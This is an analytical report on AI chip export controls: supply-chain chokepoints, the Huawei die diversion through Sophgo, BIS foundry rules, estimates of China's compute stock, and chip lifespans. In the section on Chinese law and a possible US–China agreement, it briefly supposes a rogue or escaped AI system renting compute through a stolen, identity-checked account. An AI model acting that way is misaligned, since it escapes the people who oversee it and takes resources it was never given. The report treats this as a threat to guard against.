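None of these eight countries can make an advanced AI chip on its own. Nearly all the chips in their data centers came through a few companies in the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the United States, and the governments there can block a chip before any host country has to act. People in the field call this "upstream" control, as opposed to "downstream" rules on who owns or rents the chips afterwards.

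### From silicon to finished chip

An H100 starts as a disc of silicon in a TSMC factory. Lithography machines print circuits on the disc with light, while other machines etch it, add layers and inspect the result. The finest features need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML sells EUV lithography machines. TSMC cuts the finished disc into dies, the rectangles of silicon that do the calculating. Each die needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it, because ordinary memory can't supply data fast enough. Packaging then joins the die and the memory into a single unit.

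| Stage | Main suppliers | Concentration | Governments with most control |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML | One supplier | Netherlands, United States |
| Other chipmaking machines | Applied Materials, KLA, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | A few firms | United States, Japan |
| Fabrication | TSMC, with Samsung and Intel far behind | One dominant firm | Taiwan, South Korea, United States |
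| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Three firms | South Korea, United States |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, with ASE, Amkor and others | One dominant firm, but many smaller ones | Taiwan, United States, South Korea |

A refusal at any stage of manufacture prevents the chip from being finished, so these governments can restrict supply to Johor or São Paulo without Malaysia's or Brazil's cooperation. Memory and packaging are especially scarce. The US House Select Committee on China reported in 2026 that all three memory makers expected demand to exceed supply that year and that TSMC's packaging lines were a severe bottleneck.

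The governments still have to agree on what to refuse. In 2019 the first Trump administration and the Dutch government kept EUV machines out of China, and the committee says this is why China still cannot make the most advanced chips at scale. The governments were less strict about older deep ultraviolet machines, which many Chinese factories could still buy. China's share of ASML's sales of those machines rose from 26% in 2022 to 70% in 2024. The committee expects foreign suppliers with so much Chinese business to resist tighter controls.

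### How US law reaches a Taiwanese factory

The foreign direct product rule puts an H100 made in Taiwan under US export regulations wherever it goes, and covers almost every other advanced chip made outside China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considers it "extremely challenging" to make a chip that exceeds its performance thresholds without US technology, software and tools.

BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended this approach to chipmaking equipment. A machine built abroad can now fall under US rules if it would help certain Chinese factories make advanced chips. The December 2024 package also restricted high-bandwidth memory and added 140 entries to the Entity List, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2024).

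This assumes that the manufacturer knows what it is making and for whom. TSMC makes chips that other companies design, so it relies partly on those companies for this information.

### The dies that reached Huawei

Huawei had been under a strict US export ban since 2020, but in 2023 and 2024 it obtained dies from TSMC through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that ordered them as its own products. The scheme came to light in October 2024, when the research firm TechInsights found a TSMC die in Huawei's Ascend 910B. TSMC stopped the shipments and began an internal investigation.

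Estimates of the number of dies differ. Government officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that TSMC had made more than 2 million of the dies and that Huawei had all of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis estimated that $500 million worth of silicon wafers yielded about 2.9 million dies, in an account reposted on SemiWiki. The House committee also puts the number at nearly 3 million.

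Huawei's newer Ascend 910C uses two of these dies, so 2 to 2.9 million dies would be enough for 1 to 1.45 million chips. The committee says the 910C is generally viewed as comparable to an H100. If we accept that generous comparison, the dies could have supplied roughly as much computing power as all Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. The real contribution was probably smaller, because some dies are lost in packaging and each chip also needs memory. Adding this computing power to the ownership estimate would double-count Huawei's chips, which the estimate already includes.

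Memory could have been a second barrier, but TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Acquired Over 2 Million AI Chip Dies Manufactured by TSMC* (2025) reports that Huawei had stockpiled enough for more than a year of production. Notebookcheck describes a teardown that found memory from Samsung and SK Hynix in the 910C. Patel still expected a memory shortage to hold back Chinese production once the stockpile ran down, which suggests that controlling a second stage can limit the damage when control of the first fails.

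TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more, about twice what Patel thinks the order was worth. It has also stopped doing business with other customers over similar concerns. But a penalty would not recover the dies, which cost Huawei about $170 each, very little compared with the price of a finished AI chip.

### Presuming that a chip is controlled

Before the Huawei case, BIS had told factories to treat a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory as a warning sign. A customer could stay under that transistor count or misstate the chip's performance. The factory had trouble checking because some contracts kept it from examining the design file, and even the design file may not show how fast the finished chip will be. A separate packaging company could also combine harmless-looking dies into a controlled product.

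The foundry due-diligence rule of January 2025 reversed the burden of proof. (A foundry is a factory that makes chips designed by others.) As ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* explains, foundries and packagers must presume that a logic chip belongs to the strictest class of AI chip if they make it with a 16/14-nanometer or newer process, or with transistors that aren't flat. This covers a huge number of ordinary phone and laptop chips, so the rule offers three ways to overcome the presumption:

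- **A trusted designer.** BIS began with a list of 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, Google's parent Alphabet and Apple. Designers from Taiwan and many US partner countries could also qualify temporarily as "authorized" if they gave the foundry information about themselves.
- **A check by the foundry.** The foundry packages the chip itself and confirms that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
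- **A check by an approved packager.** One of 24 listed companies packages the chip and confirms the count.

Chips without high-bandwidth memory can qualify under other transistor limits. BIS chose the manufacturing process and transistor count as criteria because companies can verify them more easily than a chip's performance.

The 30-billion limit is still high enough to let some powerful chips through. An H100 has 80 billion transistors and a TPP of 15,832. If performance rose in proportion to transistors, a similar chip with 29 billion would have a TPP of about 5,700, above the 4,800 threshold for the strictest class. Such a chip would still need a license for China, but the foundry's transistor check wouldn't reveal that. The House committee wants BIS to abolish these exceptions and vet designers faster instead.

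Foundries must also send BIS quarterly reports on the chips they make for authorized designers, with product names and quantities. The reports don't cover chips made for approved designers, including Nvidia, by far the largest supplier of AI chips. For the smaller designers they do cover, the reports don't show which data center eventually receives the chips.

### What changed in November 2026

The foundry rule had a legal weakness because it told companies how to classify a chip but relied on the AI Diffusion Rule for the worldwide license requirement. When the Trump administration stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it was unclear whether a foundry still needed a license to send a presumed AI chip to an unvetted designer in a country such as Singapore. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, argued in a July letter that the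 change had reopened the route Huawei used.

John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, raised the same problem (*Moolenaar*, 2026). He asked BIS either to confirm that foundries still needed a license or to write a new worldwide requirement for them. He said many companies already behaved as if the requirement remained in force. The gap may therefore have let through fewer chips than Warren feared, but no public count exists.

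The November 2026 rule narrowed the ways to overcome the presumption. The Korean journalist 이 (2026) explains in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that the two transistor checks no longer help designers that are located, or have an ultimate parent, in country groups D:1, D:4 or D:5. They also don't help designers in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. These designers can use only the trusted-designer route, which is closed to companies with a Chinese parent.

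| Designer | Routes under the January 2025 rule | Routes since November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Trusted designer | Trusted designer |
| Malaysian start-up, not yet approved | Either transistor check | None until BIS approves it |
| Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company | Either transistor check | None |
| Philippine start-up secretly working for a Chinese company | Either transistor check | Either transistor check |

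The last row shows the remaining risk. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the change gives the government oversight of designers in countries that already face a license requirement for AI chips. The Philippines doesn't face one, and the same rule formally abolished the worldwide requirement. A front company there could therefore pose as an ordinary designer, and the foundry would have to discover the Chinese connection through its own checks.

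The new restriction is also expected to hurt Samsung's foundry and Korean packaging companies. Smaller designers that had not won approval were the main users of the transistor checks.

### New chips and existing chips

Upstream control acts on the flow of new chips. Its effect on the total depends on how quickly the total is growing. Take a stock of 100 chips at the start of a year. If it grows 3.3-fold, there are 330 at the end, of which 230 arrived during the year:

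(3.3 − 1) ÷ 3.3 = 0.70, or 70%

At the ends of Epoch AI's range for growth, 2.7-fold and 4.1-fold, the share is 63% and 76%. Applied to the real stock of about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, the central figure means that manufacturers had delivered about 14 million of them in that year alone. (The calculation ignores retired chips.)

If the governments had stopped all deliveries at the start of the year, the stock would have stayed at 100 instead of reaching 330, a 70% cut. After two years the cut would be 91%. But the original 100 chips would still be running, and whoever had access to them would keep it.

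The effect would also take time to appear in data centers. Installing chips may take one or two quarters, so computing capacity could keep growing for months on chips already sold. A ban on new lithography machines would work even more slowly, because factories could continue to use the machines they have. But these machines need constant spare parts, software updates and repairs, which gives their makers some influence after the sale.

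A chip's maker normally has much less influence after delivery. TSMC knows that it made a die for Nvidia, but not whether the finished chip is in Frankfurt or Johor. The Taiwanese and American governments can't learn this from TSMC's production records, so they need a downstream rule, such as one requiring delivery reports or customer checks.

Governments can use their control over production to introduce such rules. If a rule required location reporting for every new chip, and the stock kept growing 3.3-fold a year, the rule would cover 70% of the stock after one year and 91% after two. No existing rule requires this for every sale.

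### Can upstream control make up for gaps downstream?

The House committee argues that the United States and its allies hold the chokepoints that will determine whether China can lead in AI. On this view, some rented or smuggled chips are tolerable, because a company must keep getting new chips to stay at the frontier. The growth figures support this, since a cloud provider with 5% of the world's capacity would have only 1.5% a year later if it could buy no more chips while everyone else kept growing.

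But the committee also describes how ByteDance reportedly got around the chokepoints by using about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200s (about 91,000 H100e) in Malaysia through a company called Aolani Cloud. The project was worth more than $2.5 billion. The trusted designer and the foundry could both have followed every rule, because the chips didn't go to China and US rules did not yet cover rentals. The United States could have used its control over manufacturing to stop those chips, but no rule required it to.

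The November rule now requires a license for a rental of that size, so officials could threaten the provider's future chip supply if they learned about the rental. A provider that hides its Chinese customer, or doesn't know about it, can keep buying chips. Upstream control can therefore make up for weak penalties downstream, but not for missing information about who uses the chips.

How much upstream control matters depends on what the actor needs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a barred company has 100,000 H100e, just enough to train a competitive model today, and that the requirement triples every year. If the company can get no more chips, it will have a third of what it needs next year and a ninth the year after. More efficient methods might close part of the gap, but upstream control clearly hurts the company. By contrast, a criminal group might need 1,000 H100e for a fixed task.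 Even if every chip factory in the world stopped tomorrow, at least 36 million H100e would still exist, and the group would need less than 0.003% of them.

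## Assessing China's own supply of AI chips

A little over 2 million H100e of AI chips are probably in China, where US rules have almost no practical effect once a chip is running. The United States can claim jurisdiction over an Nvidia chip in Beijing, but it can't send inspectors, and the Chinese government has no reason to enforce American license conditions. That government could restrict the chips' use itself, since it has police, licensing powers and a lot of influence over China's technology companies. An assessor needs to know how large the Chinese supply is and whom the government would keep from using it.

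### Adding up the parts

ChinaTalk estimated the supply by counting the chips that Chinese companies had obtained by each route, mostly up to the end of 2025:

| Part | H100e | 90% range | In Epoch AI's ownership figure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD chips bought legally | 463,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Yes |
| Huawei chips | 701,000 | 560,000–1.1 million, with the next row | Yes |
| Chips from other Chinese designers | 204,000 | See above | No |
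| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | No |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | No |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | 1.16 million |

(ChinaTalk's second article on the subject quotes the total as 2.7 million, but the parts add up to slightly more than 2.8 million.)

The two rows marked "Yes" add up to 1.16 million H100e, which matches Epoch AI's ownership data exactly. ChinaTalk took most of those numbers from Epoch AI, so the match is not independent confirmation. Of the other 1.7 million H100e, about 60% is rented and most of the rest is smuggled. The other Chinese designers add little because their chips are weak. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, has sold an estimated 470,000 chips with a combined capacity of only 70,500 H100e.

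Chinese companies can use about 2.8 million H100e, but that includes chips they rent in other countries, to which the Chinese government has no territorial claim. Without the rented chips, about 1.8 million H100e were in China at the end of 2025. That figure would be 1.1 million if every part of the estimate were at the low end of its range, and 3.0 million if every part were at the high end.

Chips made abroad through proxies have no separate row because they are already counted among the Huawei chips. ChinaTalk counts 600,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910B, which uses one die, and 650,000 of the 910C, which uses two, for a total of 1.9 million dies. TSMC made between 2 million and 2.9 million dies for Huawei's proxy, enough for all of these chips. SMIC, China's leading chip factory, also makes Ascend dies, so Huawei may have kept some of TSMC's in stock. Even so, the 701,000 H100e are a poor guide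 to what China can manufacture by itself.

The H100e also understates China's capacity for inference, the work of running a finished model. Nvidia designed the H20 for China with slow arithmetic and fast memory, and Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million of them. Each counts as only 0.15 H100e, yet ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than an H100 at inference. If each H20 counted as one H100 for inference, China's total would rise by almost 1.3 million H100e. This matters for an actor that wants to run many copies of a model but doesn't plan to train one.

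### Checking the total against demand

ChinaTalk's second article started from the work that Chinese AI systems do. It estimated that chatbots, business software, recommendation systems, surveillance and other uses keep about 237,000 H100e busy at any moment. The calculation then has three steps:

- Chips that serve users are busy about 55% of the time, so 237,000 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 431,000 H100e.
- Training takes another 128,000, for a total of about 560,000.
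- Only about 20% of all the chips China has bought are in use, so 560,000 ÷ 0.20 = 2.8 million.

The result matches the supply-side count, and the two writers did not compare numbers until they had finished. But the match depends on the 20% figure, which the article describes as a judgment based on conversations and other people's estimates. At 10% the total would be 5.6 million, and at 30% it would be 1.9 million.

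The 20% adjustment also seems to count idle chips twice. ChinaTalk describes the 20% as the share of the whole fleet operating at a given moment, but the 560,000 already includes idle chips. Training uses about 298 million H100e-hours a year, equal to 34,000 chips running nonstop, so the number at work at any moment is about 271,000. If that is 20% of the fleet, the fleet has about 1.4 million chips. If the fleet has 2.8 million, more than 90% of it is idle, which would be strange in a country where the price of an H200 server tripled in a year. The demand-side figure is compatible with the supply-side one but adds little confidence.

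A reader of the first article pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. One petaflop is 10^15 operations per second, so this equals about 1.6 million H100e if the figure is for 16-bit operations, or half that if it is for 8-bit ones. The 16-bit result is fairly close to the 1.8 million above. It is unclear whether the government's figure includes smuggled chips.

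### What holds back Chinese production

Chinese factories have to make AI chips without EUV machines, which lowers their yield (the share of dies that work). *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) puts SMIC's yield below 50% and TSMC's at 90% for comparable chips. From a hypothetical wafer with 60 dies, TSMC would get 54 working dies, enough for 27 of the two-die 910Cs. SMIC would get fewer than 30, enough for at most 14. China can make up for this by processing more wafers, at a higher cost.

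High-bandwidth memory is now probably the tighter limit. Since December 2024, US controls have kept Chinese chipmakers from buying the most advanced types. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) reports that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, planned to start limited production of one such type, HBM3E, by the end of 2026. About 20% to 30% of its HBM3E chips were usable, compared with about 70% at the South Korean market leader, SK Hynix, so CXMT would have to make 2.3 to 3.5 times as many chips to get the same number of usable ones. In tests, its HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation. EconoTimes' *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production* reports that production has since begun.

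Huawei says its newest chips, the Ascend 950 series, use memory of its own design. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year*, notes that Huawei hasn't said who manufactures this memory and that no Chinese company makes high-bandwidth memory in volume yet. Until outsiders know who makes it, they can't tell how many Ascend chips Huawei can finish.

Rising prices suggest that the shortage is real. Huawei raised the price of its Ascend 950DT to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), an increase of 20% to 50% in two months according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) puts the increase at 60%.

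A finished Ascend may also perform below its rating. The 910C is rated at 752 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 76% of an H100's speed, but the Chinese AI company DeepSeek measured it at about 60%, according to Blablová and Rahman. At 60%, ChinaTalk's figure of 650,000 910Cs would equal 390,000 H100e instead of 499,000. That would lower the overall total by only 4%, so the rating is a minor source of error in the count.

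Software makes a bigger difference to what the chips can do. Developers describe Huawei's programming tools as unstable and badly documented, and Huawei has had to send engineers to help large customers move their code. Many Chinese companies therefore train models on Nvidia chips and use Ascends for inference. Huawei compensates for weak individual chips by connecting more of them, in clusters that will soon hold up to 100,000. The Chinese government clearly wants its companies to train on Ascends as well, but in September 2026 leading laboratories such as DeepSeek still relied largely on Nvidia chips to train their models.

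### How many chips Huawei makes

Huawei does not publish its output, and the available figures conflict. Blablová and Rahman reported 200,000 Ascend 910Bs in 2024 and a target of 400,000 Ascend chips in 2025. The total of 600,000 over two years is less than half of ChinaTalk's count of 1.25 million. Some of the difference may be chips that Huawei assembled from its stock of Taiwanese dies, but nobody outside the company can verify this.

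There is no reliable total for China's domestic supply of AI chips in 2026. The best available clue is DeepSeek's order for at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs, which it plans to install at a data center in Inner Mongolia. Huawei has said that a 950-series chip can perform about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, roughly half as many as an H100, so the order would equal about 81,000 H100e. Epoch AI gives the same figure for the Huawei site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, which may well be the same project, so adding the two could count the same chips twice.

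Huawei plans to release the Ascend 960 in 2027 and the 970 in 2028, each with twice the computing power of the chip before it. This would add to the total computing power Huawei supplies only if it can still make enough chips, and the new models will also need more advanced memory.

### Washington's sales policy and Beijing's import limits

The US government has changed its policy on Nvidia's sales to China several times. In April 2025 the Commerce Department began requiring a license for the H20, which amounted to a ban because it froze orders. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, lobbied President Trump and warned that the company would lose $5.5 billion. In July Nvidia announced that it would get licenses. The reversal seems to have had little effect on China's stock of chips, since ChinaTalk counts no H20 sales after April.

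Later in 2025 Trump went further and said he would allow sales of the H200, which calculates as fast as an H100 and has more memory. Since January 2026 the United States has reviewed license applications case by case. The chips come from Taiwan but must pass through the United States, which charges a 25% tariff on them, before going to China. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, for up to 100,000 chips each, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

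Beijing then became the main obstacle, because Chinese officials want companies to buy domestic chips. In July they reportedly told several firms that they could import limited numbers of H200s for training but should use Chinese chips for inference. The total was expected to stay below 200,000. The first deliveries entered China in August under Chinese import licenses. By November several large internet companies had about 10,000 each, while about 600,000 more H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). US export rules have treated Hong Kong as part of China since 2020, so these chips faced no further US barriers.

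The size of that stockpile is doubtful. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, and deliveries up to July had been negligible. If those sales covered 600,000 H200s, each chip would have cost $4,000, a small fraction of the normal price. Nvidia may not yet have booked most of the chips as sales, or there may be fewer of them than Reuters' two sources believe.

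On November 17 Nvidia said it had stopped shipping US-approved AI chips to China and had no current plans to resume, without explaining why. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) notes that the halt may not be permanent.

Chinese companies have also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a graphics card weak enough to export to China. If each card stays below a TPP of 4,800, it equals at most 0.3 H100e, so the full order would equal at most about 900,000 H100e. Nvidia can't make nearly that many cards. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia blames "outdated" curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*, reported that the company might fill 5% to 10% of the order, or at most about 90,000 H100e. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China's massive $70 billion GPU order* puts the share at 1% of a larger order, or roughly 60,000 cards and less than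 20,000 H100e.

### A forecast for 2026

The researcher Erich Grunewald forecast that China would acquire the equivalent of about 320,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026. The forecast, which excludes rentals, has a 90% range of 150,000 to 600,000. At 2.53 H100e per B300, the central figure is about 810,000 H100e.

| Source | Forecast for 2026 | By early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed H200s (60%) | 486,000 H100e | Probably 30,000–100,000 in the mainland; up to 600,000 in Hong Kong |
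| Huawei chips made in China (25%) | 202,000 H100e | No reliable total; memory shortage |
| Smuggled chips and Ascends made abroad through proxies (15%) | 121,000 H100e | No reliable total |

If the two rows without data turned out as forecast and 50,000 H200s entered the mainland, China would have acquired about 374,000 H100e, or 148,000 B300-equivalents, just below the bottom of the range. If Beijing released the whole Hong Kong stockpile, the total would rise to 385,000 B300-equivalents, well above the central forecast. So Grunewald was roughly right about how many H200s would be on offer, but erred in expecting Beijing to let them in.

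China now has about 2.2 million H100e (the 1.8 million from the end of 2025 plus about 0.4 million), or 5% to 6% of the world's stock. One decision by the Chinese government could quickly raise that total by more than a quarter.

### What Chinese law requires

China regulates AI mainly at the point where a company offers it to the public. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public in mainland China a generative AI service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the internet regulator. The rules don't cover models that a company uses only for research or internally. They also have no computing threshold like the EU's 10^25 operations, so a developer can finish a very large training run before it has to file anything.

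Data centers and cloud companies also need a telecommunications license, and large new sites go through an energy review, so officials know where the big ones are. Besides real-name registration, the Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep logs for at least six months and give the police and state security agencies technical help when asked. Operators of important systems must also register them with the police. None of these laws appears to limit how many chips a customer may rent or to require reports of large rentals.

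Suppose a criminal group wants to rent 1,000 H100e from a cloud company in Shanghai. The company asks for a Chinese business registration, an identity document and a phone number registered to a real person. The group could pass these checks by paying a local resident to set up a company, much as the hidden buyer in Lisbon did. The police have the legal power to get the records and have the account closed quickly if they become suspicious, but they may have no reason to investigate.

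A rogue AI would have trouble registering an account itself but less trouble using a stolen one, whose owner has already passed the identity check. The Chinese government can limit companies it generally supports, and it has kept ByteDance and Alibaba from importing as many H200s as they want.

Beijing's control is weaker over smaller dealers. Sellers in mainland China offered servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips for more than 20 million yuan each in October, although Washington had not licensed those chips for China. Small quantities of H200s have also entered through intermediaries while large imports are pending approval. The authorities either don't know who has these chips or knowingly tolerate it.

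### Chinese chips in other countries

Huawei's cloud business has let foreign customers rent clusters of Ascend 950 chips since November 30, 2026, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). A company barred from American clouds could now rent from Huawei, and the provider checking its identity would be accountable to the Chinese government.

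Sales of the chips themselves are at an earlier stage. Malaysia is considering the Ascend 910C for a $494 million national AI project run by state-linked Telekom Malaysia. Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project* describes this as the first known case of a foreign government choosing Chinese AI chips over American ones, but Malaysia had not announced a decision on a supplier (Wang, *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud*, 2026). Huawei is also competing to build an AI data center for Egypt's government, which led US officials to work on a rival bid (Bloomberg report translated in Сизов, *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США*, 2026). In June, the head of Huawei's Latin American cloud business said the company was considering deploying Ascends there too (Patrick,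 *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*, 2026).

Exports of Huawei's chips are small so far. Malaysia's whole budget would buy about 13,000 chips at the 950DT's price. If those chips were 910Cs, they would provide roughly 10,000 H100 equivalents of computing power. The DayOne campus in Johor has 58 times as much. Huawei can't meet demand in China, so each chip it exports leaves one fewer for Chinese customers.

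These exports still matter because they let other countries get advanced chips without American approval. The United States has warned other countries against using Ascends and could punish a buyer by withholding Nvidia chips, but it can't make Huawei apply for a license. If Telekom Malaysia bought Ascends, control over who used them would depend on Malaysian law.

### A gap or a pool under one government

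China's own AI chips can be seen as a gap in any control system led by the United States. A Chinese company that Washington wants to stop can use them with its own government's approval, so for that company the controls cover none of the 2.2 million H100e. American controls on memory and chipmaking machines only slow the growth of this supply, and they will slow it less if CXMT solves its yield problem.

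The more hopeful reading is that one government has authority over nearly all of these chips. Covering Southeast Asia would take separate laws in Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and elsewhere, while an agreement with Beijing could cover more capacity than all known sites in the region combined, including the DayOne campus. It could also cover Huawei's overseas rentals, because Huawei has to obey Chinese law. The H200 dispute shows that Beijing can hold back hundreds of thousands of chips that its largest companies badly want, which is more control than most host governments have exercised.

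Such an agreement could work only against actors that both governments want to stop. Neither benefits from letting a fraud ring or an escaped AI system use its data centers, so they might agree to check who really owns large customers and to warn each other about suspicious ones. China would not agree to deny computing power to Alibaba. The United States would also struggle to verify compliance without access to Chinese providers' customer records.

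Smuggled chips would be the hardest to include in an agreement, because their owners have good reasons to stay off any register. ChinaTalk estimates that these chips make up about a quarter of the computing capacity in China, so an agreement that covered everything else would still leave out about 450,000 H100e.

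## Accounting for chips exported before the rules applied

About a tenth of the computing capacity counted in China consists of chips that Nvidia sold there legally before the United States restricted those models. Export controls apply when someone moves a chip or changes its use, so each new rule leaves previously exported chips unaffected as long as they stay in place and their use doesn't change.

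Buyers also hurry when they see a rule coming. An employee of a Chinese server company said the company had received notice of the October 2023 rule at the start of that month, about two weeks before the announcement, according to TrendForce's *China's Related Companies Brace by Stockpiling Due to New U.S. Chip Ban* (2023). Fortune (2023) reported that Nvidia had expected to have until mid-November and was rushing to deliver orders meant for 2024, but said a week after the announcement that the rule already applied.

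The AI Diffusion Rule gave buyers four months before its caps were due to take effect, and Tom's Hardware linked a surge in shipments to Malaysia in early 2025 to the approaching deadline. The caps never took effect, but the chips had already been delivered. In November 2026 the government put the new rule into force only three days after filing it for public inspection. Morrison Foerster notes that some shipments already on their way have another 30 days, so a few chips may still be arriving without a license.

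### Sorting the stock by rule

ChinaTalk counts 197,789 A100s sold to China before October 2022, equal to 62,363 H100e, and about 3,000 of AMD's comparable MI250X. Nvidia sold the same A100 worldwide, so China's share is an estimate. The count may also omit sales from 2020 and 2021, in which case the real stock is larger. ChinaTalk presents it as two years of sales, but the numbers come from Epoch AI, which describes this part of its data as chips sold in 2022 before the first controls.

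Over the following year Nvidia sold China 121,077 A800s (38,175 H100e) and 116,423 H800s (116,423 H100e). The H800 was an H100 with slower connections to other chips. These counts are more certain because Nvidia designed both chips for China. That year's legal sales provided about 2.5 times as much computing power as all the A100s counted before them. China also bought the later H20s legally, but those sales came after the October 2023 rule.

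Nobody has published a comparable count for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil before November 2026. The upper limit is the 6.5 to 8 million H100e outside the United States and China, of which Europe probably has about 2 million. The lower limit is the 584,000 H100e at the DayOne campus in Johor.

Trade data suggest that the five countries had well above the lower limit. Malaysia imported about $6.45 billion of GPUs from January to April 2025, more than in all of 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025*. The Aolani Cloud project cost about $69,000 per B200. At that price, Malaysia's imports would equal 93,000 B200s, or 235,000 H100e, though some of the chips may have since left the country. An assessor could reasonably enter "at least 0.6 million H100e, quite possibly more than 1 million" for Southeast Asia and "unknown" for Brazil.

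Whether a chip counts as exported before the rules applied depends on the buyer's headquarters as well as the date. The headquarters test has applied since November 2023, so a chip that reached a Chinese company's subsidiary in Johor in 2025 without a license is a possible violation and doesn't belong in the stock from before the rules. This could affect many chips. Megaspeed reportedly imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025, and C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, says Megaspeed's owners may have ties to China.

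The stock of chips in Southeast Asia may have almost stopped growing for now. In late November, Nvidia reportedly halted server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia while it worked out how to comply with the new rule (TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026)).

### How long the chips last

People often say that a heavily used AI chip lasts three years at most. In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, Goedecke traced the claim to an anonymous investor's post quoting an anonymous Google architect.

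The best long-run data come from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. *SSH-Net* (2026) analyzes 19,319 of its GPUs, of which 1,127 lost their connection to the rest of the machine and 3,093 had memory errors that the hardware could not correct. In total, 22% failed in nearly seven years, or about 3.5% a year if the failures were spread evenly.

*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes a much higher failure rate based on the same machine, about 0.3 a year, because it takes 2.8 years as the average time to failure. At that rate, 88% of the GPUs would have failed within seven years. The 2.8-year average probably covers only the chips that did fail.

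Titan is an imperfect guide to newer chips, which draw more power. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (2023) also links both types of failure to bad resistors on Titan's circuit boards, a defect that other models may not share. Cooling also affected survival. Goedecke notes that more than 95% of the GPUs in the best-cooled part of each cabinet survived three years.

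The annual failure rate for recent chips is usually given as 9%. David Bader, a data scientist quoted in *How long can Big Tech's AI bet really last?* (2025), gives that rate for GPUs in general, and SpaceDaily reports the same rate from a Meta study of its Llama model. But some failures are temporary. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues studied 1,168 Nvidia GPUs over 855 days in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025). In one case, an error disabled a machine for 23 hours until a reboot fixed it. On average, the machines were available 99.5% of the time.

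*ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month at IBM, with many failures needing repair by the vendor. Without repairs, IBM would have lost between a fifth and almost half of its hardware in a year. A permanent loss rate of 3.5% to 9% a year is therefore reasonable for an owner who can get repairs, but it may be too low for one who can't.

Owners keep old chips running. Goedecke reports that the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired an A100 server, and that Google has said it runs eight-year-old TPUs at full load. *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025) puts the typical life of a supercomputer at five to seven years.

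An owner may still retire a working chip because a new one does more computation per unit of electricity. In Blablová and Rahman's table of chips, a B200 performs 2.9 times as many 16-bit operations per joule as an A100, so a data center owner who can't get more electricity has good reason to switch. According to Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), a chip is also worth almost nothing once its power and cooling cost more than its output earns. But both points assume that the owner can buy new chips and wants to make a profit, which may not be true of a barred company or a criminal group.

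### Aging a stock

To age a stock, an assessor needs to know when the chips were sold, how fast they fail and how fast the world's total is growing. Start with all the AI chips in the world four years ago. Emberson's trend of 3.3-fold growth a year gives:

3.3⁴ ≈ 119, and 1 ÷ 119 ≈ 0.84%

Even if every chip still worked, the old stock would make up only 0.84% of the world's capacity today. Over four years, 87% of the chips would survive at a loss of 3.5% a year (0.965⁴), and 69% at a loss of 9% (0.91⁴). The stock's share of capacity has therefore fallen by more than 99% mainly because total capacity has grown, since less than a third of the chips would have been lost even at the higher rate.

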